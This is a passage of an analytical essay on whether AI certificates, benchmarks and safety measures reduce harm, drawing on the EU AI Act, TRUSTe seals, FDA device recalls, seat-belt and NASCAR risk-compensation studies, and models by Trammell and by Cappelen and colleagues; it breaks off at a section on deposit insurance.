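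Systems also change after certification. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must have a high-risk system assessed again, or assess it again itself, after a "substantial modification". *Article 43*, the European Commission's online edition of the provision, includes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. The exception spares providers a new assessment after every small update, but the certificate then covers versions that did not exist at the time of the assessment. Sometimes the surroundings change instead of the system. A new assessment of the software alone would not have revealed the differences in data that affected Google's mammography system in British hospitals.

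Finally, the providers most eager for a certificate may be those who least deserve it, because a seal adds little to a famous provider's reputation but a lot to a dubious one's. Strict tests keep dubious providers out, but if the tests are lax, so many of them get certified that the seal becomes a bad sign. Economists call this adverse selection and first studied it in markets such as insurance, where the people who expect to claim are the keenest to buy.

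### Adverse selection in website trust seals

Edelman found adverse selection among websites with TRUSTe seals. The study covered about half a million of the most visited sites, as ranked by a large American internet provider. It compared TRUSTe's membership list with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, where Edelman sat on the advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software filled in web forms with a different email address each time to see which sites sent junk mail. It also installed programs from the sites on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

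By these tests, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without one (2.5%). The difference remained after Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type. It also remained among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests than simple pages do.

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less if it had the seal.

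TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Edelman found little sign that TRUSTe was strict once a site was certified. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and it had concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

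Still, TRUSTe and Edelman could both be right. Suppose the sites that applied had a failure rate of 7% and the required changes brought it down to 5.4%. Certification would then have cut the failure rate by almost a quarter, but the certified sites would still have been worse than average. People who were going to use those sites anyway would have been safer, while someone who left an ordinary site for one with a seal would have more than doubled their risk. In the earlier example of two AI systems, total harm fell when users moved to the certified one, but this happens only if the certified system is the safer of the two.

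Seals can also get worse with time. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, but the untrustworthy share of its members was 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the early members by their later conduct. He suggests that these good early members gave the seal a reputation that worse sites could profit from until users noticed the decline. TRUSTe also had little immediate reason to refuse anyone, since it collected certification fees only from the sites it accepted.

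A stricter scheme, the Better Business Bureau's BBBOnLine privacy seal, did better. It required a satisfactory record of handling complaints and examined applicants in more detail. Of its 287 sites in the sample, 3 were untrustworthy, or 1.0%. At the rate for sites without the seal, there would have been about seven. The difference might be due to chance, and it was not statistically significant in Edelman's regressions. Strict checking was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later stopped accepting new applicants.

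A voluntary AI certificate could disproportionately attract untrustworthy providers, as TRUSTe's privacy seal did with websites. Compulsory marks largely avoid this problem because every provider must have one. But when a provider needs an outside assessor under the AI Act, Article 43 generally lets it choose any of the approved organisations, known as notified bodies. A provider with a weak system could therefore look for a lenient assessor.

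### Can benchmarks prove that AI is safe?

Even a strict certifier needs a test that predicts how a system will behave in use. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that no such test exists for deep learning, the method behind most current AI. They think regulators wrongly treat benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test cases, like crash tests.

The argument begins with why crash tests are informative. Regulators drive a car into a wall at 50 km/h to predict how it will perform in future crashes. Newton's second law, F = m × a, lets them generalize from the test: at a lower speed the car decelerates less, so the force on it is smaller, and a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30. Drug trials similarly draw on theories about the body, such as how a patient's weight affects the right dose. In both cases, regulators use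 a causal theory to choose a few tests that can represent many future events.

Deep learning has no comparable theory. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model to fit whatever patterns improve its results, and researchers mostly cannot tell which patterns it has found. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests. All the dangerous requests on the list happen to contain the word "help". A model that refuses any request with that word would get a perfect score but still answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb". They conclude that a benchmark of any size may not indicate how a model will behave in future.

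That conclusion is too strong. They concede that drug regulation works reasonably well even though approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Theory helps researchers design a trial, but the results apply to later patients largely because those patients resemble the ones in the trial. Similarly, if testers draw cases at random from those an AI system will handle, the failure rate in the test is an estimate of the failure rate in use, regardless of how the system works internally.

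The margin of error is also easy to calculate. If a system fails with probability p, its chance of passing n random cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, its chance of passing 3,000 cases is about 5%, so 3,000 random cases without a failure are good evidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. The toy passed its test because the test was a short, made-up list. A large random sample of what children say to the toy would probably include dangerous requests without the word "help", if children make them at all often. MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, likewise didn't need an explanation of the software to measure how many cancers radiologists found with AI support.

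To show by random testing that a disaster happens less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million cases without one. Random testing also gives little protection against people who search for the one phrasing that makes a chatbot misbehave, and its estimates go out of date when the users or tasks change. It can therefore support a claim about how often software misses cancers in a particular screening programme, but it can hardly support the claim that nobody can get a chatbot to help build a weapon.

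Stanovsky and colleagues would require human approval wherever an AI system is used for high-risk decisions. Safety would then depend on how well people check the system, and they may check it less well if they trust it.

A second problem with benchmarks is that a "safety" score may mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of abilities, such as mathematics and medical knowledge, into the single weighted total that best separated the models. This total accounted for about 71% of the variation between them. The paper then compared how the total and various safety benchmarks ranked the models. The correlation was 79% for MT-Bench, which tests whether a model gives the kind of answers people prefer, and 62% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models. The ability tests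 had an average correlation of 67%, so the two "alignment" benchmarks were about as close to general ability as ability tests are to one another.

A company could thus train a larger model, get a higher alignment score and truthfully advertise the improvement without having done any work on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with ability. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may differ for current models.

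The cause of an improvement doesn't matter, though, to someone deciding how far to rely on a system. If a more capable model makes fewer mistakes in reading scans, harm per use really has fallen. But according to the paper, a more capable system could also do more damage in the hands of someone malicious, even though it has fewer random accidents. A single score that rises with capability can't show which effect is larger. Users may also give a more capable system harder tasks, in which its errors do more harm.

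### What European and American schemes check

The table compares what the public sees under the main current schemes with what someone has checked. "Frontier" models are the most powerful general-purpose ones.

| Scheme | Applies from | What the public sees | What has been checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | CE mark, declaration of conformity, database entry | Procedures and technical documents, usually by the provider itself |
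| EU AI Act: AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | CE mark, declaration of conformity | The same, with an outside body if the law on that product requires one |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework, report on each new frontier model | The developer's own assessment |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The developer's own assessment |
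| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027, audits from 2028 | Much the same as in California | Compliance, by an independent auditor every year |
| US federal review before release | Order of June 2026 | Whether a model comes out, and when | Not public |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards and national bodies that providers need were late. The CE marks on AI products in 2026, such as Vara's for mammography, are therefore based on older product laws and don't show that a product meets the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Most systems already on the market when the new rules begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

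Once the rules apply, providers in most of the listed areas will assess their own systems. Under the procedure reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the law's requirements. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need a notified body if the provider hasn't fully applied recognised standards. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, that body examines the quality management system and the documentation, and continues to monitor the quality management system. Langley (2026), in *EU AI Act conformity assessment explained*, lists the same results for both routes: a technical file, a declaration of conformity, a CE mark and an entry in an EU database. A buyer therefore can't tell from the mark alone whether anyone other than the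 seller checked the system.

Self-assessment may reduce harm, because a provider that signs a false declaration risks a fine and writing the documentation may reveal faults. But the reduction could be anything from nothing to a great deal, and the CE mark does not show how large it is.

The American state laws concern catastrophic risks from frontier models, so they have little to do with whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice. In California, large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the results, and states how far outside evaluators took part (DLA Piper, 2025). A developer that used none can say so and still comply. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that developers may black out parts of the framework to protect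 trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

Readers do at least get something to examine. Similar information under the EU's AI Act goes to regulators and not to the public, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm. A detailed report may also reassure people less than a mark does, because it can describe failures as well as successes. New York's law is much the same. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law will also require developers to disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

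On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this independent verification with earlier laws that rely on developers' own reports.

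An Illinois audit should make it harder for a company to publish a framework and then ignore it. But the developer writes the framework, so a company that keeps modest promises could pass while one that falls slightly short of ambitious promises might not. A clean audit is therefore better evidence that a company keeps its commitments than that its model is safe. If people come to think "audited" means "safe", the Illinois scheme will mislead them just as any other certificate for procedures would.

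Outsiders know very little about the federal review. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which the US government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the arrangement works as a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

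These interventions suggest that the review has some force, and it may well have stopped something dangerous. But when a model is released after a review, users know only that the government did not prevent it. If officials tested whether the model would help with cyberattacks, for example, their approval would be no reason to trust its legal advice. A person who relies on the model more because "the government tested it" cannot find out whether the tests covered their use. Some of the results may need to be secret, but it is harder to justify withholding the list of risks that officials test for, which users would need to judge how far the review applies to them.

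### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medicine is one of the few fields where researchers can count what happens to AI products after an official review. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,247 AI-enabled medical devices by late August 2025, up from fewer than 700 in 2023. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but does not require a new study in people.

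Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared devices with the FDA's recall records up to November 2024. They found that 60 devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices overall, which suggests that the review missed faults that soon became apparent in use.

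Recall rates are an imperfect measure of harm to patients. Some recalls fix a fault before it hurts anyone, and some harmful faults never lead to a recall. A scanner that overheats is easy to notice, but software that misses one tumour in fifty may do so for years. A low recall rate can therefore mean that devices are safe or that nobody is checking them closely. Because every device in these studies had been through FDA review, the studies can't show how much safer the review made them.

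Recall records can show whether stronger evidence goes with fewer recalls. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, and half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% for those where this information was missing.

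This is the best evidence here that tougher requirements improve safety, and it also counts against the idea that testing AI reveals nothing about its later performance. But much of the raw difference could have other causes. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices, and hardware can break for reasons unrelated to AI. Careful companies may also be more likely both to run a clinical study and to build a good device.

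When Ren, Zheng and colleagues took such features into account, the gap shrank. For a typical combined device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. If recalls are a fair proxy for harm and the study itself causes the difference, requiring one would cut harm per use by about 25%, and use could grow by a third before it cancelled the gain. Based on the raw rates, the cut would be about 67%, and use could triple. The true cut might be outside the range of 25% to 67%, because both modelled estimates are very uncertain (1.2% to 12.7% with a study and 1.6% to 16.8% without).

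The most common problems among the recalled products involved how people used the device, including using the software in ways the manufacturer did not expect. Such problems were reported for 31 of the 903 devices, and manufacturers had recalled 12 of those 31. They had recalled 3.6% of the other 872. A reviewer can assess a device only for the uses the manufacturer describes, and people evidently used some of these devices in other ways after the FDA had authorised them.

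## Risk compensation: taking more risk because protection works

A safeguard can work as designed and still save fewer lives than its designers hoped, because people who feel protected may take more risk. Economists have tested this idea mostly on cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made carmakers fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other devices (Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023). The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the rules had not reduced road deaths.

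### Peltzman's claim about car safety rules

Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, so the devices should have cut deaths by about 17%. Peltzman thought two things had offset nearly all of this gain. First, some buyers would have wanted safer cars even without a rule, so the rules changed less than the engineers assumed. Second, better-protected drivers drove with more "intensity", his word for the speed and thrills that people can get only by giving up some safety. For riskier driving alone to cancel the whole gain, it would have had to raise deaths by 20%.

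*Automobile Safety Regulation*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, uses a small model to show how a rational driver might give up the entire reduction in accident risk that a safer car offers. The driver picks an accident risk r, between 0 and 1. Driving intensity equals S × r, where S is the car's safety, so a safer car allows more speed at the same risk. The driver's satisfaction is intensity multiplied by the chance of avoiding an accident, or S × r × (1 − r). This is largest at r = 0.5, whatever the value of S. If the car becomes twice as safe, the driver drives twice as intensely and crashes just as often. If the driver had kept the same intensity, the risk would have fallen from 50% to 25%. The result depends on the formula for satisfaction, and the chapter notes that drivers with other preferences might keep part of the reduction.

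Peltzman's research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate, and found no benefit. Trends over time suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars, while pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents increased. Comparisons between places did not show this pattern. Seat belts cannot protect pedestrians, so if more pedestrians die after a belt rule, drivers may have changed how they drive.

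Peltzman's findings depended on his estimate of what would have happened without the rules, and critics attacked that estimate. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, found the conclusions unwarranted because Peltzman had combined death rates that should have been kept separate and used poor proxies for some of the theory's variables. When Robertson corrected these problems and accounted for the involvement of cars and motorcycles in the deaths, the same model indicated that regulation had saved lives. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt the time-series equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction, as Peltzman had done.

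*Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used records of 236,000 vehicles in crashes from 1975 to 1978. After adjusting for vehicle type and age, it linked the federal standards to substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile and estimated that they had saved about 37,000 lives. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more.

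Peltzman no longer defends the study's methods. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, a 2016 interview, he called it "a primitive piece of work" that an undergraduate would have to redo today. He still defends the theory that drivers respond to protection, and says the remaining dispute is about how much they respond in particular cases.

### Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws allow a better test because American states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, by Cohen and Einav, covers the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. It also uses estimates of how many people wore belts, mainly from counts by observers at road junctions.

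In a simple comparison, states where more people wore seat belts had more traffic deaths, both inside and outside cars. This may be because people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, but some earlier researchers took such results as proof of compensation. (A study of AI certificates could go wrong in the same way if the hospitals with the hardest cases were the most eager to buy certified software.) To avoid this problem, Cohen and Einav looked only at changes in belt use that the laws had produced. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, while laws that the police could enforce only after stopping a driver for something else raised it by about 11.

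Each additional percentage point of seat belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not change significantly, and neither did the number of accidents in the 17 states with usable figures. These results don't rule out some compensation. In one version of the analysis, the estimated rise in deaths outside cars was about 13% of the fall in deaths inside them, with a margin of error from a small fall in deaths outside cars to a rise equal to about 40% of the lives saved inside. In the other version, deaths outside cars fell slightly.

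Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, whereas the government expected 5,536. They attribute the difference to measurement rather than reckless driving. The government had calculated the benefit of belts from belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, then applied it to the different rate of use that roadside observers recorded.

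One of Cohen and Einav's results does fit Peltzman's theory. In the second version of their analysis, laws with stronger enforcement were associated with about 9% more deaths outside cars. They could not explain this increase, and it did not appear in the first version. Even if the increase were real, it would be far too small to cancel out the reduction in occupant deaths. About 5,000 people outside cars died each year, so a 9% rise is roughly 440 deaths. The same laws were associated with a fall of about 6% in some 35,000 occupant deaths, or roughly 2,100 fewer deaths.

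*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the study with data up to 2019. The stronger laws cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, while the effect of the weaker laws depended on the statistical method. The puzzling rise in deaths outside cars was no longer significant over the longer period. But when populous states were given more weight, changing from a weak law to a strong one was associated with more such deaths in three of four versions of the analysis, so some risk compensation is quite possible.

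Early results do not seem to have overstated the benefit of seat-belt laws, which could have happened if drivers took years to notice that they were safer and only then took more risks. In one of Anderson and colleagues' models, occupant deaths were about 4% lower in the first year of a strong law, a difference that might have been chance, and 8% lower after four or more years.

### Racing drivers

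A racing driver who goes faster might win, which is a bigger reward than the few minutes a commuter would save. Racing is also easier to study. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) examined NASCAR, the American stock-car series, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*. Sobel explained in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that this let them compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer. They found that making cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015).

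If harm rises in proportion to recklessness, the drivers' total harm still falls by about 8%, since 0.9 × 1.02 = 0.918. They would have had to become 11% more reckless to cancel the improvement. There were more accidents but fewer injuries in total, so safety did not backfire, contrary to the headline in Insurance Journal.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *"Rubbin' Is Racin'"*, studied a restraint that makes a racing driver's head move with the body in a crash. Without it, the belts hold the body while the head keeps moving, which can fracture the base of the skull. According to the Fraser Institute's chapter, they found that the restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race increased.

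NASCAR made the device compulsory in 2001, and tracks began replacing their concrete walls with energy-absorbing ones in 2002, according to NASCAR's *A legacy of safety*. Seats also improved, so it is hard to say how much of either change was due to the restraint. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* reported 3,000 crashes over five years and no deaths in competition. At the average rate for American highways, 5 deaths per 1,000 crashes, there would have been 15 deaths.

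*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (2011) estimates that Formula One safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, possibly because drivers took enough extra risk to cancel the benefit.

### How much of the gain people give up

In the better studies, people usually keep most of the safety gain. Compensation offset about a fifth of it in NASCAR. For seat-belt laws, the best estimates of the offset range from zero to about an eighth, and 40% is barely consistent with the data. The Formula One result shows that a complete offset is possible, but Formula One drivers are an unusual group whose job is to drive as fast as they dare.

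Airbags and anti-lock brakes are a possible exception on ordinary roads. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006) found that they had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had used the extra safety to make faster trips. This doesn't establish that there was no effect, but the Fraser Institute's chapter mentions later studies in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely, which could help explain the finding.

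Partial automation in cars steers and keeps a safe distance while the driver is supposed to watch the road. Drivers can cancel the safety gain by looking away instead of by speeding, which is closer to what happens when someone stops checking an AI system's output. As an invented example, suppose an attentive driver fails to react to 2 in every 100 dangerous situations, and automation halves the number of those situations. The gain would disappear if the driver missed 4 in every 100 of the situations that remained. A driver who looked at a phone for a tenth of the journey, and missed everything that happened during that time, would miss about 12 in every 100, and total harm would be about three times as high as without the automation. If the driver was good at watching the road to begin with, even a little distraction can cancel the gain.

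### An argument against measures that save lives

Opponents of a safety measure can use risk compensation to dismiss its benefits without measuring them. The Fraser Institute's chapter opens with Peltzman's statement that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". It then describes the NASCAR study but leaves out Robertson's critique and the evidence that belt laws save lives. It ends with the economist George Hilton's view that regulation is the worst possible way to organise an industry.

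Believing in a full offset can lead to avoidable deaths. Cohen and Einav estimated that 500 to 1,200 fewer people would die each year if all states with weak enforcement of belt laws switched to strong enforcement. A legislator who accepted Peltzman's original result would have seen no reason to switch. But Peltzman says it is "ridiculous" to see the work as an argument against seat belts.

Supporters of the theory often point out that people would drive very carefully if a spike on the steering wheel pointed at their chest. In a milder example, the economist David Henderson writes in an Econlib post that he once slowed from at least 65 miles an hour to 55 while his seven-year-old daughter unbuckled to fetch a book from the back of the car. These examples make it hard to deny that people respond to danger. But a case against a safety measure also needs to establish the size of that response,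 and the examples don't show whether the response to a seat belt cancels 5% of its benefit or all of it.

### Trammell's model of an AI developer

Philip Trammell's model treats an AI laboratory much like Peltzman's driver. As before, S is the safety work that others have done, C is how capable the laboratory's system is or how widely it deploys it, and k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The laboratory chooses C to maximise its gain if all goes well, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe:

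(C + k) × e^(−C/S).

A small increase in C makes a good outcome more valuable but less likely. Per unit of C, the value rises by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and the probability falls by a proportion of 1/S. The laboratory raises C until these proportions are equal, at C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, even a small increase from zero isn't worth the risk, so the laboratory deploys nothing and survival is certain.

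Substituting C = S − k into the formula gives a survival chance of e^(−1 + k/S). When k is positive, this chance falls as S rises. The table shows the results for k = 1, first with no limit on C and then with C capped at 3.

| Safety work (S) | C without a limit | Chance of survival | C with a limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
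| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

Trammell explains the first result by comparing safety work to a price cut. If carrots become cheaper, people will probably buy more carrots, but not necessarily more potatoes. Similarly, when safety work lets a laboratory get more capability for the same risk, the laboratory may increase capability until it is no safer than before. When k is positive, it goes further and ends up at greater risk, because it had been limiting capability to protect a life that was already worth having.

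The limit on C changes the result because a laboratory that has reached it can't respond to further safety work by increasing capability. Aviation probably followed this path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early improvements led more people to fly, but later ones made each flight safer because airlines had little reason to fly more recklessly, which would gain passengers almost nothing. In the model, the limit could come from technology, a lack of profitable uses or a law. Trammell doubts that the switch would be as abrupt as in the table, and expects some compensation even near the limit.

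So far the laboratory has judged S correctly. A visible safeguard might change what the laboratory believes without changing the danger, or the reverse. Start with k = 1 and S = 2, where the chance of survival is 61%, and leave C unlimited:

- Safety work rises to 4 and the laboratory knows it. It chooses C = 3, and the chance of survival is 47%.
- Safety work stays at 2, but a misleading certificate convinces the laboratory that it is 4. It again chooses C = 3, and the chance of survival is 22%.
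- Safety work rises to 4 without the laboratory noticing. It keeps C = 1, and the chance of survival is 78%.

Misjudging safety greatly changes the level of risk, but it need not change how the laboratory responds to more safety work. If the laboratory always believes that S is twice its true value, raising S from 2 to 4 lowers the chance of survival from 22% to 17%, a cut of just over a fifth. The chance falls by the same proportion, from 61% to 47%, when the laboratory judges S correctly. Secret safety work seems best in theory, but Trammell points out that most research makes a system safer only if the laboratory knows about it and uses it.

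The model assumes a single laboratory that does no safety work. It therefore leaves out two important possibilities, that a laboratory might leave more safety work to others and that competition might strengthen the incentive to take risks. Most of the results also depend on how much caution is holding developers back. Trammell's example of possible compensation in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of an AI model's answers. It makes models more reliable, and so may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable ones. But in 2024 Trammell thought that safety concerns were not yet restraining developers much, so safety work could do little to loosen that restraint. That could change once a system could bring enormous benefits but also carries a serious risk of catastrophe.

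### The climb to Armageddon

In Trammell's model, safety work can do harm because a laboratory chooses to take more risk. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* (2024) that it could do harm even if nobody becomes less careful. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, the climber asks for chalk to improve their grip. With the chalk, the climber will get higher before falling and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so it would be kinder to refuse.

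Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen. (Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

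Cappelen and colleagues present the argument against adopting the safety measures as a puzzle, in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion few people will accept. They don't apply it to sterilising surgical instruments or locking the front door, because neither increases the underlying danger.

Optimists argue that safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues respond that every safety measure relies on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, which causing damage does not. Even if safety kept pace on average, one temporary lapse in a very powerful system could be enough to cause serious harm.

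These points make failure certain only if the risk doesn't fall quickly enough. If the risk of failure is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that AI never fails is about 81%. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without a failure is 37%, and failure will come eventually. Human fallibility is a reason to expect some lasting risk, but it doesn't prove that the risk can't keep shrinking. If failure isn't certain, the benefit of safety measures in making it less likely has to be weighed against the harm of making it worse. If they cut the chance of failure from 100% to 19%, the failure would have to be more than five times as bad to cancel the gain.

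Taking more risks because of a safeguard doesn't always make a later failure worse, since some safeguards also limit the damage. With NASCAR's restraint, for example, drivers crashed more often but were hurt less. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to a rock face might be a great idea for a similar reason. The handles would help a climber get higher, but the climber could also grab them to slow a fall.

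They are less hopeful about AI, partly because a measure that limits damage may also make the date of failure less predictable. If damage grows at an increasing rate, this unpredictability raises the average damage. Suppose damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. An even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 has the same average date but does (25 + 225)/2 = 125 units on average. The mathematics is correct, but a measure that also halved the damage would bring that average down to about 63, below the original 100.

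The premise also concerns only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we should obviously save it, although the first attack will then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. They reply that AI disasters, unlike these attacks, may not be fixed in advance, and that a small early disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one. That is possible, but the case for withholding safety then depends on how governments and companies would react to a disaster, which the four premises do not settle.

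The third premise, that safety measures mean AI is more powerful when it first fails, is true of some measures and false of others. It is true if a measure delays failure and AI's power grows at the same speed as it would have without the measure. But testing and review can also slow development. Suppose power grows by 1 unit a year and AI would fail in year 10, at a power of 10. A safety measure that delays failure to year 15 but slows growth to 0.6 units a year leads to failure at a power of 9. Safety measures may also speed up development because, as Cappelen and colleagues point out, AI that seems safe could attract more funding.

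Some moral philosophers would make exceptions to the principle that we should avoid whatever we expect to make things worse, for promises for example, but few would rest their case for AI safety on those exceptions. It is harder to decide what counts as worse. A longer period of AI development may bring decades of medical and scientific progress before anything goes wrong. Cappelen and colleagues call such benefits highly speculative, since powerful AI could create a virus as well as cure cancer. But their second premise is also a forecast about AI systems that do not exist yet, so it deserves the same doubt.

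The argument is strongest against measures that only postpone failure while AI becomes steadily more powerful. It is not a reason to oppose limits on that power, and Cappelen and colleagues name bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences. In Trammell's model, too, more safety work raised the chance of survival once capability had reached a limit.

### When compensation is likely to be large

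People can compensate only for protection they have noticed. A NASCAR driver puts on the restraint before every race, but a hospital may not notice that a software update has halved the number of missed tumours. If the update comes with a new certificate, the hospital is more likely to notice and to cut back its own checks. This is a reason to improve safety quietly, but only up to a point, because a hospital that doesn't know about the improvement might keep rejecting correct results.

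The extra risk also has to bring some reward. A little more speed can win a race, but it saves a commuter only a few minutes and an airline passenger almost nothing. That may be why compensation seems stronger in racing than on ordinary roads. With AI, the reward is often time. A radiologist with a long queue gains a lot by reading faster, and a company competing to release a model first may gain even more by shortening its tests. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash for their own peace of mind gains little by skipping a second source. They also bear the harm themselves if the answer is wrong, unlike a company whose insurer pays.

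Finally, people must be free to change what they do. Trammell gives the example of heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because fear of it keeps most people away. If heroin became as safe as alcohol, Trammell expects that more people would eventually use it than now drink, and that it would kill more people than alcohol does. By contrast, a clinic that already runs its software on every image can respond only by checking less, and a compulsory second reading would limit how much less it could check.

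## Deposit insurance and the incentive to take risks

A racing driver who goes faster because of a better head restraint still gets hurt in a bad crash, but a bank's owners can take risks whose losses fall partly on others. If their loans go bad and the bank fails, the owners lose only what they put in, and deposit insurance repays the depositors, usually up to a limit. More than a hundred countries have such insurance, according to Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt's *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline* (2024). Governments adopted it to make banking safer, and economists have argued for decades about whether it makes banking riskier instead.

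### Why banks suffer runs

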